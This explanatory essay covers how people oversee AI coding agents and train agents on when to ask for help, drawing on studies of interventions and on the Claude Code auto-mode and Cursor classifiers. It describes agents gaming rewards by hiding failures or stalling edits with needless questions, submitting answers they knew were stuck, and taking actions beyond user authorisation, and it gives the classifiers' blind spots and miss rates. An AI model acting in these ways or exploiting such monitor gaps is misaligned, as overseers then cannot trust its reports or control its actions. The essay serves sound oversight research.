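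The work also differs. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns that involved writing code but 2.7% of those that involved explaining or testing it, and the most common specific request was for an explanation. Many SWE-chat users also give precise technical instructions, so agents have less to ask about. The change to Claude Code's default permission mode in August 2026 is a less likely explanation, because the SWE-chat rate stayed fairly stable from January to September. A team measuring how often its agents ask should count questions in plain text as well as calls to the tool.

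### Turning a log into training examples

The usual method is to cut each recorded run into steps and make each step a training example. The example contains the instruction, everything that had happened so far, and the action the agent was about to take. Its label is "ask" if a person intervened at that step and "continue" if nobody did. A model trained on these examples learns to estimate how likely a person is to intervene.

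Applied to Ines's session, the recipe gives some poor labels.

| Agent's step | Label from the log | Better label |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a library installation, which Ines approves | Continue | Continue |
| Edits the file that sets the column order | Continue | Ask |
| Starts the test command, which Ines interrupts | Ask | Continue |
| Asks how to resume after a crash | Ask | Ask |
| Writes a function that duplicates an existing one | Continue | Continue |
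| Splits the day into hours by local time | Continue | Neither |

The test command was harmless, and Ines stopped it only because she had just seen the earlier edit. The last step doesn't fit either label. Asking Ines about local time might not have helped, since she hadn't thought about the clocks going back. The agent should have written the code correctly, or at least tested it with times from that night.

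The "continue" examples need as much care as the "ask" examples, because there are far more of them. If users of other agents interrupt as often as Claude Code users do, SWE-chat contains roughly one interruption for every 190 tool calls. A model that always predicted "continue" would be right more than 99% of the time but useless, because it would never predict an intervention. It's better to measure how many of the actual interventions the model predicts and how many false alarms it raises.

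Good "continue" examples are steps that a person evidently looked at and accepted, or that a later review found to be sound. Steps that ran while nobody was watching should have no label. The "continue" examples should also include actions similar to those people objected to. If all the "ask" examples are file edits and most of the "continue" examples are file reads, the model will learn only that edits are risky.

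Test examples should come from different sessions than training examples, and preferably from different repositories. The same problems tend to recur within a repository, so a model could otherwise score well by memorizing them.

A team can then train either the agent itself or a separate predictor that pauses the agent when an intervention looks likely. The predictor is easier to adjust, because changing its threshold changes how often the agent asks without affecting the agent's other behaviour. Training the agent takes more work, but the agent also has to learn what to ask, and a predictor only determines when to pause.

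### Predicting interventions in web browsing

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* applies this method to a data set called CowCorpus. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each completed ten set tasks and ten of their own choice with an agent in their web browser. The agent proposed each action, and the person could let it proceed, pause it or take over. This produced 400 runs with 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human actions. The runs averaged fewer than a dozen actions, so they provide little evidence about work that lasts for hours.

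The researchers grouped the participants by how often, how much and when they intervened, and whether they gave control back. They describe four styles:

- Takeover users seldom stepped in, usually did so late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
- Hands-off users let the agent do nearly everything.
- Collaborative users stepped in selectively and earlier, then gave control back.

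The researchers chose how many groups to divide the 20 people into, and each group is small. But the differences between groups are large enough to matter for training, because when a hands-on user doesn't intervene, it means something different than when a hands-off user doesn't. The researchers excluded the hands-off group when they trained their models because it had no interventions to predict.

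They tested the models on 251 steps, 37 of which had interventions. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Model | Interventions predicted (of 37) | False alarms (of 214 other steps) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "continue" | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 188 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no training on these data | 16 | 59 | 68% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no training on these data | 12 | 55 | 68% |
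| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 | 85% |

Training raised accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the untrained models. Gemma's accuracy rose because it had predicted an intervention at almost every step before training and rarely did afterward. The trained Gemma was exactly as accurate as a model that never predicts an intervention, and it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Its warnings did become much more reliable, with half of them correct, compared with about one in five for Gemini. The commercial models in the comparison date from 2025, so current ones might do better without this training.

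The researchers also put prediction models into a working browser agent, which then asked for help only when an intervention looked likely. Sixteen people rated it on a seven-point scale, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the earlier agent. The average rating for whether the agent saved them time rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the predictions were well timed. Only four of the 16 had used the earlier agent, so most of the comparison is between different people. The new agent also stopped asking for confirmation at every step, and many people would welcome that no matter how it chose its remaining questions. A control group using an agent that asked equally often, but at random moments, would have separated the effect of asking less from the effect of timing.

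### Learning from corrections

Robotics researchers have worked on learning from interventions for much longer. A robot trained only on an expert's demonstrations learns only from the situations the expert gets into. Once it makes a small mistake, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, so it tends to make a larger mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method that trains a learner on situations its own mistakes lead to. The learner acts, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The researchers add these labeled situations to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat.

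Labelling every situation takes a lot of work, and it's awkward for a person to steer a vehicle that isn't responding to them. *HG-DAgger* (2018) therefore lets the expert watch and take control when necessary. The learner trains on what the expert does after taking control. The method also uses the moments when the expert takes over to learn how uncertain the learner can be before it becomes unsafe. Roboticists call this human-gated, because the person decides when to step in.

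In a robot-gated method, the robot decides when to request help, for example when several versions of its model disagree about what to do next. But *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) points out that people may not step in at those moments. Its method instead learns to predict when people would step in, and it requests less help as the robot improves.

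Some newer methods let the person and the robot share control, rather than giving it to one or the other. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's corrections with the robot's own actions. Other methods vary how much each record counts in training. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Sirius, which weights training data based on the history of interventions.

Coding logs are less useful for these methods than driving recordings. When a driver takes the wheel, the recording shows both that something was wrong and what to do instead. Pressing Escape only signals a problem, so Ines has to type the correction, and the log may not contain it if she fixes the problem in her own editor.

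Language models can at least learn from what people type. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' follow-up messages in ordinary chats. They compared how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or part of a word) of its answer with and without knowledge of the user's next message:

*A* = log [ *P*(token, given the conversation and the follow-up) / *P*(token, given the conversation) ]

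Training makes tokens with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. After seeing the complaint, the model gives the extra words a lower probability. If the probability of one of those words falls from 0.6 to 0.1, its *A* is about −1.8, so training makes it less likely.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on about 50,000 such exchanges. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with another model's, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. These exchanges came from a collection that favours conversations with feedback. When the researchers used a random sample of conversations instead, the gains were smaller and performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly.

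Training a model to imitate the logged answers worked badly. The win rate of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of the answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A team that trains an agent on its full session logs without using the corrections risks teaching it the mistakes people objected to.

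This method teaches a model what the user wanted, which isn't always the right lesson. If Ines tells the agent to restart a crashed job from the beginning, the model may learn to assume that everyone wants this. But another developer might want to resume from the last finished batch, so the agent should learn to ask. A single follow-up message can't show whether a preference is widely shared, so one would have to compare how different people responded to similar choices.

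### Training on planted gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, avoided uncertain labels by designing tasks in which the agent needed to ask questions. They took 300 coding and database tasks and removed or made unclear three to five pieces of information in each. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being given a definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied the missing information only if a question addressed one of the gaps.

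Most gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. So asking all the questions at the start of a long run is unlikely to be enough.

The researchers scored the agents on precision, the share of questions that addressed a gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolved. Their main measure, Ask-F1, combines the two:

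Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. If it resolves 80% of the gaps but only 8% of its questions are relevant, it scores 14.5%.

With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39%. On the coding tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. The other three models, all from early 2026, did worse. GPT-5.4 rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude sometimes did, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

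Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask about missing information. It earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something general about noticing missing information.

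The point values encourage asking, however. In a task with four gaps, finding one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 points, so a question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of addressing a new gap. That threshold is reasonable when a simulated person answers immediately, but an agent working overnight shouldn't stop for a question that is irrelevant five times out of six.

Other work focuses on how an agent judges its own chances of success. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the choice between acting and escalating as a trade-off between the harm from an error and the time a person would spend helping. It reports that models differ widely in when they escalate, even within one family, and that model size doesn't explain the differences. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and hands the task to a stronger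 model when that looks worthwhile. The method depends on accurate estimates, and most of the evidence for it comes from simulations.

Intervention records could supply realistic examples of missing information for this kind of training. In Anthropic's data, missing context or corrections were the most common reason for an interruption, and such an interruption often reveals a fact the agent didn't have. Ines's team could turn hers into a task in which the accounts software depends on the column order but the instructions don't mention it. They would check that the agent usually fails without this fact and succeeds with it, then reward the agent for asking about it any time before the edit. They could take the missing fact from the log without having to treat 9:31 as the right moment to ask.

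The translation projects and the materials study together logged only 45 interventions, far too few to train a predictor. In several cases, people told the system how to handle similar problems in future. A team with a few dozen interventions will probably benefit more from written instructions and a handful of test tasks than from training.

### Silence, delay and differences between people

A predictor trained on an intervention log learns when people step in, and so also learns when they tend not to pay attention. If the testers' answers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment were used as training examples, 86% of the dangerous commands would be labeled "continue".

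If people missed the same share of every kind of problem, a team could correct for this. Let *p* be the chance that the agent should ask at a certain kind of step, and *d* the chance that a person who should step in does so. The rate of interventions in the log is then *p* × *d*, ignoring unnecessary ones. If *d* were constant, the riskiest steps would still have the highest rates, and the team could lower the threshold for asking.

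But *d* varies with how visible the problem is. Suppose an agent should ask before half of its changes to access permissions and a fifth of its changes to page layout. If people notice 10% of the permission cases where it should have asked and 60% of the layout cases, the log will show interventions on 5% of permission changes and 12% of layout changes. The predictor would then have the agent ask about layout first, even with more data of the same kind.

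Some training methods can treat a user's silence about an answer as mild approval. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that when a user's next message was unrelated to the model's answer, their method usually left the model almost unchanged, as it should, but occasionally it slightly reinforced the answer. One such update hardly matters, but they could add up, because most failures in a log are followed by a message about something else.

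Delay causes a different error, because a person can object only after noticing the problem. The label therefore falls on a later step than the one where the agent should have asked. The timing score in the web-browsing study makes this worse because it counts the moment the person intervened as the correct one. A model that flags that moment but also flags a step four actions earlier scores 0.14 out of 1 for that intervention, even though the earlier warning might have been more useful.

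It would help if a reviewer traced each intervention back to the first step where the agent lacked the necessary information and put the "ask" label there. For pushbacks, that could be hundreds of steps before the intervention. Failures discovered weeks later can also provide labels if the team can trace them to a session.

Differences between people are harder to remove. An agent trained on everyone's records will learn mostly from those who intervene most, and may pester people who prefer to review finished work. The CowCorpus study trained a separate model for each style. Most of these models did better on their own group than the other models did, but the model for takeover users did worse on that group than the model for hands-on users, probably because the takeover data contained only 11 interventions. An agent could start with a shared model and let each person adjust how often it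 asks. For actions that could do serious harm, the threshold for asking shouldn't depend on the user's habits, since people who rarely intervene may also be the least likely to catch a mistake.

### Three reviewers, one run

A team could have reviewers mark the moments when someone should have intervened, instead of relying on what users did. Modgil (2026) tried this in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, using a run of 56 actions in which an agent fixed a bug in an astronomy program. Three trained reviewers, working separately from the same instructions, marked for each action whether the agent should pause, reconsider its approach or clarify something.

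Three people marked 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions as points where they would have intervened. No action was marked by all three, only six were marked by two, and 23 were marked by at least one. The number of "ask" labels could therefore be 0, 6 or 23, depending on whether an action needs three votes, two or one.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after allowing for chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

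Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 when people agree no more than by chance. A common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Modgil found an alpha of 1 − 0.274/0.287, or 0.047, for whether to intervene at each action. One pair agreed moderately, and another agreed less than chance would predict.

This result comes from three people and one run, so it can't show how much reviewers usually disagree. The task was also hard to explain. One reviewer marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, so Modgil discarded those labels, emphasised that interventions should be rare, and asked for new ones. The agent fixed the bug without help, so it isn't clear that any of the interventions was necessary. Reviewers might agree more about a run in which the agent deleted a database.

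People find it much easier to recognise that somebody objected than to decide when somebody should have objected. When two people judged whether messages in SWE-chat were pushback, they agreed on 85 out of 90.

Modgil also tested automatic triggers on the run. One type modelled the agent's "frustration" from its errors and fired when the level passed a threshold. Over five runs, these triggers fired on 39% to 83% of all actions, because the modelled frustration rose early and never came down. They fired too often to be useful for deciding when to step in.

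The original paper attributed this to agents not recovering from difficulty as people do. Modgil has since published a correction. The software had no rule that could register a recovery, and the part that should have let frustration fade over time never ran, so frustration could only go up, whatever the agent did. The firing rates and the reviewers' disagreement are still valid, but the triggers' failure is not evidence of how agents behave.

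Language models did little better as judges. A small one never recommended an intervention. Larger ones sometimes did, but their F1 scores against one reviewer's labels were at most 0.22 in the final tests, and one score had fallen from 0.55 to 0.22 when the same test was repeated. There were too few labels, and too little agreement between the people, to tell from these scores whether the models' judgement was bad or just different.

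Modgil suggests treating the right moment as a matter of degree. If two of three reviewers would stop the agent at some action, the label would be 0.67 instead of a yes or no. This preserves the disagreement, but it needs several reviewers per run, which is a lot of work when a run has thousands of actions. Asking reviewers only about actions with serious or irreversible effects would take less work, and they probably agree more about those.

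### Avoiding the failure or avoiding the interruption

An agent rewarded for having few interventions can earn the reward by making fewer mistakes or by making its mistakes harder to see, for example by burying a doubtful change among routine ones. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever reduces the number of interventions.

Suppose an agent fails in 10 of 100 runs, people intervene in 5 of those, and the agent loses one point for each intervention. The table shows what happens if the agent prevents 6 of the failures, or if it still fails 10 times but people now notice only 2 of the failures.

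| | Failures | Interventions | Unnoticed failures | Points lost, interventions only | Points lost with audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Agent prevents failures | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent's failures become less visible | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

With a penalty only for interventions, both changes earn the same reward. In the last column, the team also audits a random fifth of the runs and deducts five points for each unnoticed failure it finds. Each unnoticed failure then lowers the reward by one point on average, so the agent gains nothing by hiding failures. With a larger deduction, hiding a failure would lower the reward more than being interrupted would. This works only if the auditors find the failures, so they need evidence besides the agent's account, such as test results or the state of the database.

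Rewards can also produce too many questions. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes how this happened with Composer, the company's coding model, which learns from users' responses. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

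Composer might have looked like a more careful agent to someone reading only the log. Cursor noticed the problem because it tracked how much work the model did as well as how it did it. A team that trains an agent to ask should likewise track the number of questions, the share that changed what the agent did next, and the amount of work completed.

Using interventions as information is safer than penalizing the agent for them. A team can use an intervention to find a missing fact, write a test or correct a label, without rewarding the agent for preventing the next one. Some penalty for bad work is still necessary, but it should depend on the failure and be smaller when the agent asked about the problem or reported it. Otherwise, the agent has little reason to admit a mistake.

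If the team instead trains a separate predictor and rewards the agent for actions it rates as safe, the agent will learn to produce actions that get that rating, including where the predictor is wrong because people didn't intervene. Keeping the predictor out of the agent's reward avoids this. After any training on intervention records, the team should audit a random sample of runs from before and after. If interventions fell by half but audited failures didn't fall, the agent has learned to avoid interruptions.

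## Deciding which decisions go to a person

A person supervising a long agent run can carefully judge only a small share of its decisions. Choosing which decisions to send them probably matters more than sending more, because people seem to catch fewer problems as the number of requests grows.

### What refusal rates show about attention

Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that people look at plans more closely. That may well be true, but the two rates would differ even if people paid equal attention to both.

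A prompt covers one action, while a plan contains many decisions. If people object to 3% of decisions and reject any plan that contains one they object to, they would reject 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 39%, of plans with 16 decisions. People also reject plans as a normal part of drafting them. The option in Claude Code is labeled "No, keep planning", and the person then tells the agent what to change. Someone who sends back two drafts and approves the third has rejected 67% of them, though nothing may have gone wrong.

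Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove inattention either. Better evidence is that people caught only 13.6% of the planted commands and that many users avoid prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment for plans, planting a serious fault in one and counting how many people notice it.

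Plans are still worth a person's attention. The agent hasn't changed anything yet, so correcting a plan takes little more than a message. Plans also deal with direction and preference, which account for most corrections, and Anthropic finds that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan usually also switches the session to auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most permission prompts, so the approval may be the last decision a person makes for hours.

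### How developers spread their effort

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put effort into planning, partly so they would have less to review later. They split large jobs into pieces that each touched few files, and some wrote the most important lines themselves for the agent to build on.

They also checked the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One developer read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would need to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

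Four shortcuts helped them get through the reviewing:

- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed changes and summaries, expecting problems to stand out.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, which seems fair given how much code agents produce. But passing tests don't protect against silent defects, and the last shortcut means trusting the agent most where the person is least able to spot a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking it looked fine. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers matched, but two models can make the same mistake.

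A team can accept these habits and make them safer. If people rely on the plan, software can list every changed file that the plan didn't mention. People who rely on tests should read the tests more carefully than anything else. One interviewee argued that nobody would need to look at the code at all if the tests were complete and reviewed by a person, but that condition is hard to meet, as the doubled hour in Ines's export job shows.

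### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule helps to decide when an agent should ask a person before it acts. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

*p* is the chance that the action does harm, *L* is the loss if it does, *d* is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, and *c* is the loss from asking. The left side is the average loss that asking prevents.

Suppose an action has a 2% chance of causing damage that takes 600 minutes to repair, and asking a person about it takes five minutes. The expected loss without asking is 12 minutes. A perfect reviewer would prevent all of that loss, so asking would save time on average. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions would prevent only 1.6 minutes of it, which is less than the five minutes spent asking.

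| Reviewer's catch rate | Loss prevented by asking | Worth five minutes? | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) above which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 minutes | Yes | 5 minutes |
| 50% | 6 minutes | Yes | 10 minutes |
| 13.6% | 1.6 minutes | No | 37 minutes |
| 5% | 0.6 minutes | No | 100 minutes |

In this example, asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 42% of harmful actions. Below that rate, the action is still risky, but asking is a poor way to reduce the risk. A backup that cuts repair time from 600 minutes to 30 would lower the expected loss to 0.6 minutes without taking anyone's attention.

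The burden of asking a person is easy to underestimate because it includes the time they need to get back into their own work and whatever is lost while the agent waits. Each question may also make them less likely to catch a problem in the next one. Testers' catch rate for planted commands fell from 17% to 5%. If fatigue explains the drop, the expected loss needed to justify a five-minute question rises from 29 minutes to 100 over a session.

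The rule leaves out harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses and anything useful the agent learns from the reviewer's answer. No one knows *p* precisely for a single command, but a rough estimate is often enough because deleting a database does hundreds of times as much damage as a bad edit.

### Risk that rises after an error

The chance of harm changes during a run. An agent that has misread the project may build further mistakes on the first one, so a recent error is a reason to check its work more closely. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, turn this idea into a mathematical model of when a person should take over and when to hand the work back to the agent.

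A simplified version of their risk formula is

*p* = *p*<sub>0</sub> + the sum of *a* × 2<sup>−*s*/*h*</sup> over all past errors

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the risk when nothing has gone wrong recently, *a* is the extra risk just after an error, *s* is the time since that error, and *h* is the time in which the extra risk halves. Suppose *p*<sub>0</sub> is 1%, each error adds 2 percentage points, and the extra risk halves every 20 minutes. With a loss of 600 minutes, a catch rate of 50% and a five-minute question, asking pays when *p* is above 1.7%. The agent should therefore work alone at first, but check with a person for about 32 minutes after an error. If a second error comes ten minutes after the first, the checking should continue for about 47 minutes from then.

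Yan and colleagues found some evidence that errors cluster. They labelled errors in 163 AgentLogs sessions and fitted their model to some of those sessions. On the other 78, which contained 52 errors, the model predicted errors better when it took earlier errors into account. They call this analysis exploratory, and their labels are provisional.

The full model also sets how much effort the person puts into checking and applies a penalty to every handover. In simulations, a policy that switched control between the person and the agent scored better than leaving either in charge throughout. When the researchers raised the tendency of errors to trigger more errors from 0.5 to 1.5 times its standard value, the share of time under human control rose from 0.9% to 73.6% in runs that began with the agent in charge. A higher penalty for using human time lowered that share, and a higher handover penalty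 tended to keep control with whoever had it at the start. The exact figures depend on the invented settings, but the directions of these effects make sense for real teams.

In the model, the supervisor sees each error as soon as it happens. In real runs people often don't, and they can then mistake an absence of visible errors for a reason to hand over more work. Yan and colleagues note that late detection would let errors accumulate and could make steady supervision more valuable. They also note that a dangerous action may call for an immediate override, which the model doesn't cover.

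### How auto mode decides

The automated check in auto mode is a second model called the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without this check. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because people can review those edits through version control. The classifier checks the rest, such as shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the creation of subagents. Auto mode ignores very broad standing permissions, such as a rule that lets any Python program run.

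The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage reasons through the case more carefully and decides again. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic staff, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving something, and the results because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions. As a result, if an agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

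The classifier mainly has to judge whether the user authorised the action. A request to clean up old branches, for example, doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them from the shared server. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. These results are from March 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. After a later round of improvements, its miss rate on artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

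When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, the software returns control to the person. A run started from a script has nobody to ask, so the software ends it instead, according to Anthropic. An overnight run that ends this way could lose most of the night's working time.

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In current versions, interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in Auto mode unless the user or their organisation has chosen otherwise. Scripted runs start in Manual mode, where the software refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged that approval in advance.

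Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a similar system at Cursor. Its classifier can open files, so it can check what a script does before letting it run. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions get through.

The rule for asking helps explain why a filter like this makes human review more worthwhile. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, with a loss of 600 minutes. The expected loss per action is 0.6 minutes, far less than the five minutes it takes to ask. If the filter catches 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others, about 18% of the blocked actions are dangerous, and the expected loss for each blocked action is 109 minutes. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions would then prevent about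 15 minutes of loss per blocked action, well above the five minutes spent asking. This calculation combines results from two different tests, but the conclusion would hold even with fairly large errors in either.

Auto mode wouldn't have replaced any of Ines's three interventions in her two-hour run. Two of them corrected edits to files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. The third was her planned change to the live server, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

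### Correcting ordinary mistakes automatically

Meta built Wink to automatically correct the ordinary agent failures behind many interventions. *Wink* reports that its developers used language models to classify about 43,000 agent runs and found misbehaviour in 29% of them. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, repeatedly misused its tools in 14%, made changes nobody had requested in 7%, and got stuck in loops in 5%. Some runs had more than one problem.

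Every few steps, another model reads the record of the run while the agent keeps working. If it finds one of these problems, Wink adds a message to the agent's conversation, such as an instruction to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed. The engineer doesn't see the message.

Meta tested Wink for 15 days on half of its traffic. Agents recovered in 90.9% of the runs in which Wink corrected them once and 79.1% of those with several corrections. A run counted as recovered if a model judged that the agent had stopped the misbehaviour and made progress in the next 15 steps. These rates had no comparison group, and some agents had recovered before the message arrived. In a separate test with a comparison group, Wink's checks found misbehaviour 18.6% of the time when it only monitored agents and 15.1% when it corrected them, a drop of about a fifth.

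Engineers' interventions per session fell by 4.2%, much less than one would expect from the recovery rates. Most runs had no misbehaviour of these kinds to correct, and engineers also step in for reasons that Wink doesn't address, such as changing their minds. Of the failed recoveries that the researchers read, 37% failed because the agent ignored the message, which was the most common reason. Some corrections made the agent stop and ask the engineer what to do. *Wink* treats this as a drawback, but asking may be the best outcome when the agent has drifted from the task.

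A team that uses a second model to correct an agent should log that model's corrections alongside the human ones. Otherwise the intervention rate may fall while the agent still makes the same mistakes and the second model corrects them.

### The dispute over mandatory approval

Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Its main evidence is that experienced users move from approving single actions to watching and interrupting. The planted-command experiment, which came out six months later, strengthens the case, since a rule that forces people to answer hundreds of prompts would probably produce many careless approvals.

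It can still make sense for a person to approve irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run with 1,000 tool calls would contain eight, few enough for a person to consider each one carefully. An actual run could have none or dozens, because the sample mixes many kinds of work. The rate itself is also uncertain, because Claude classified the actions.

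Anthropic's argument is weaker on what should replace approval. A person who can intervene still has to notice that something is wrong, and there is little evidence that people can do this in long runs. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, and that the shift towards monitoring may be slower in other fields. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer approvals.

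Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents wears down the skills and attention that oversight requires, and that current agent design makes this worse. (Passi also worked on the interview study.) The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. A developer who stops writing code may gradually get worse at spotting its problems. If companies then train agents on tired people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

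Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and its supervisor has to keep track of a whole plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but point out that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust an agent more just because it has given one.

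Their evidence that agents cause a lasting loss of skill is limited. Much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or from developers' descriptions of their own experience. The testers' catch rate fell within single sessions, so it isn't evidence of a lasting loss either. Such a loss is plausible, but nobody seems to have followed supervisors of coding agents for long enough to measure it.

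The two sides agree that constantly prompting people about small decisions is bad oversight. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving human attention for decisions that need judgement, letting people review finished batches of work, and automating checks that need no judgement. The disagreement is over whether people who stop making small decisions remain good at large ones. A company could test this by randomly assigning some developers to do part of their work without an agent for six months, then planting faults in plans and finished code to see whether those developers catch more of them than their colleagues do.

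Current evidence suggests that requiring a person to approve every action is a poor use of attention. But it would be unwise to count all the time saved as a gain, because people may lose skill. Using some of that time for unaided work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would be a modest precaution.

### An oversight plan for one night

In late November, after fixing the doubled hour in the export job, Ines wants an agent to convert the shop's other eleven nightly jobs to batches. She will start it at 10 p.m. and check the results at 7 a.m. The numbers below are her rough guesses, in minutes of her time.

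She spends 30 minutes on the plan. Before she reads it, she writes down which jobs she thinks are riskiest, so that the agent's view doesn't shape hers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this technique. She then checks whether the plan lists every program that reads each job's output. She guesses there is a 30% chance of a misunderstanding that would waste 300 minutes of her time, and that she would catch it 60% of the time. The review therefore prevents an average of 54 minutes of wasted time.

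For decisions during the night, she compares three options. The agent can go ahead, with an expected loss of *p* × *L*. It can wake her, which reduces the expected loss to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) but takes another 60 minutes of her time. Or it can hold the decision until morning.

| Decision | *p* | *L* | *d* | Go ahead | Wake Ines | Hold until morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code on the agent's own branch | 2% | 15 | 50% | **0.3** | 60 | 120 |
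| Run a command on the test machine | 0.1% | 600 | 10% | **0.6** | 61 | 200 |
| Change the format of a file that another program reads | 20% | 300 | 80% | 60 | 72 | **27** |
| Change the live database | 1% | 6,000 | 50% | 60 | 90 | **10** |

The option that takes the least time is in bold. The agent goes ahead with edits and test commands, with auto mode checking the commands, but holds off on format changes and anything that touches the live database. Waking Ines is never the best choice, but she is up until 11:30 p.m., and until then answering a question takes her only about five minutes. So she starts the four jobs with the most open questions at 10 p.m. and the other seven when she goes to bed.

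Ines enforces the most important limit through software, because an agent can lose track of a written instruction during a long run. The test machine has no password for the live database, and a rule in Claude Code blocks any connection to the live server. She has the rule block the connection rather than ask her first, because a prompt at 2 a.m. would leave the agent waiting until morning.

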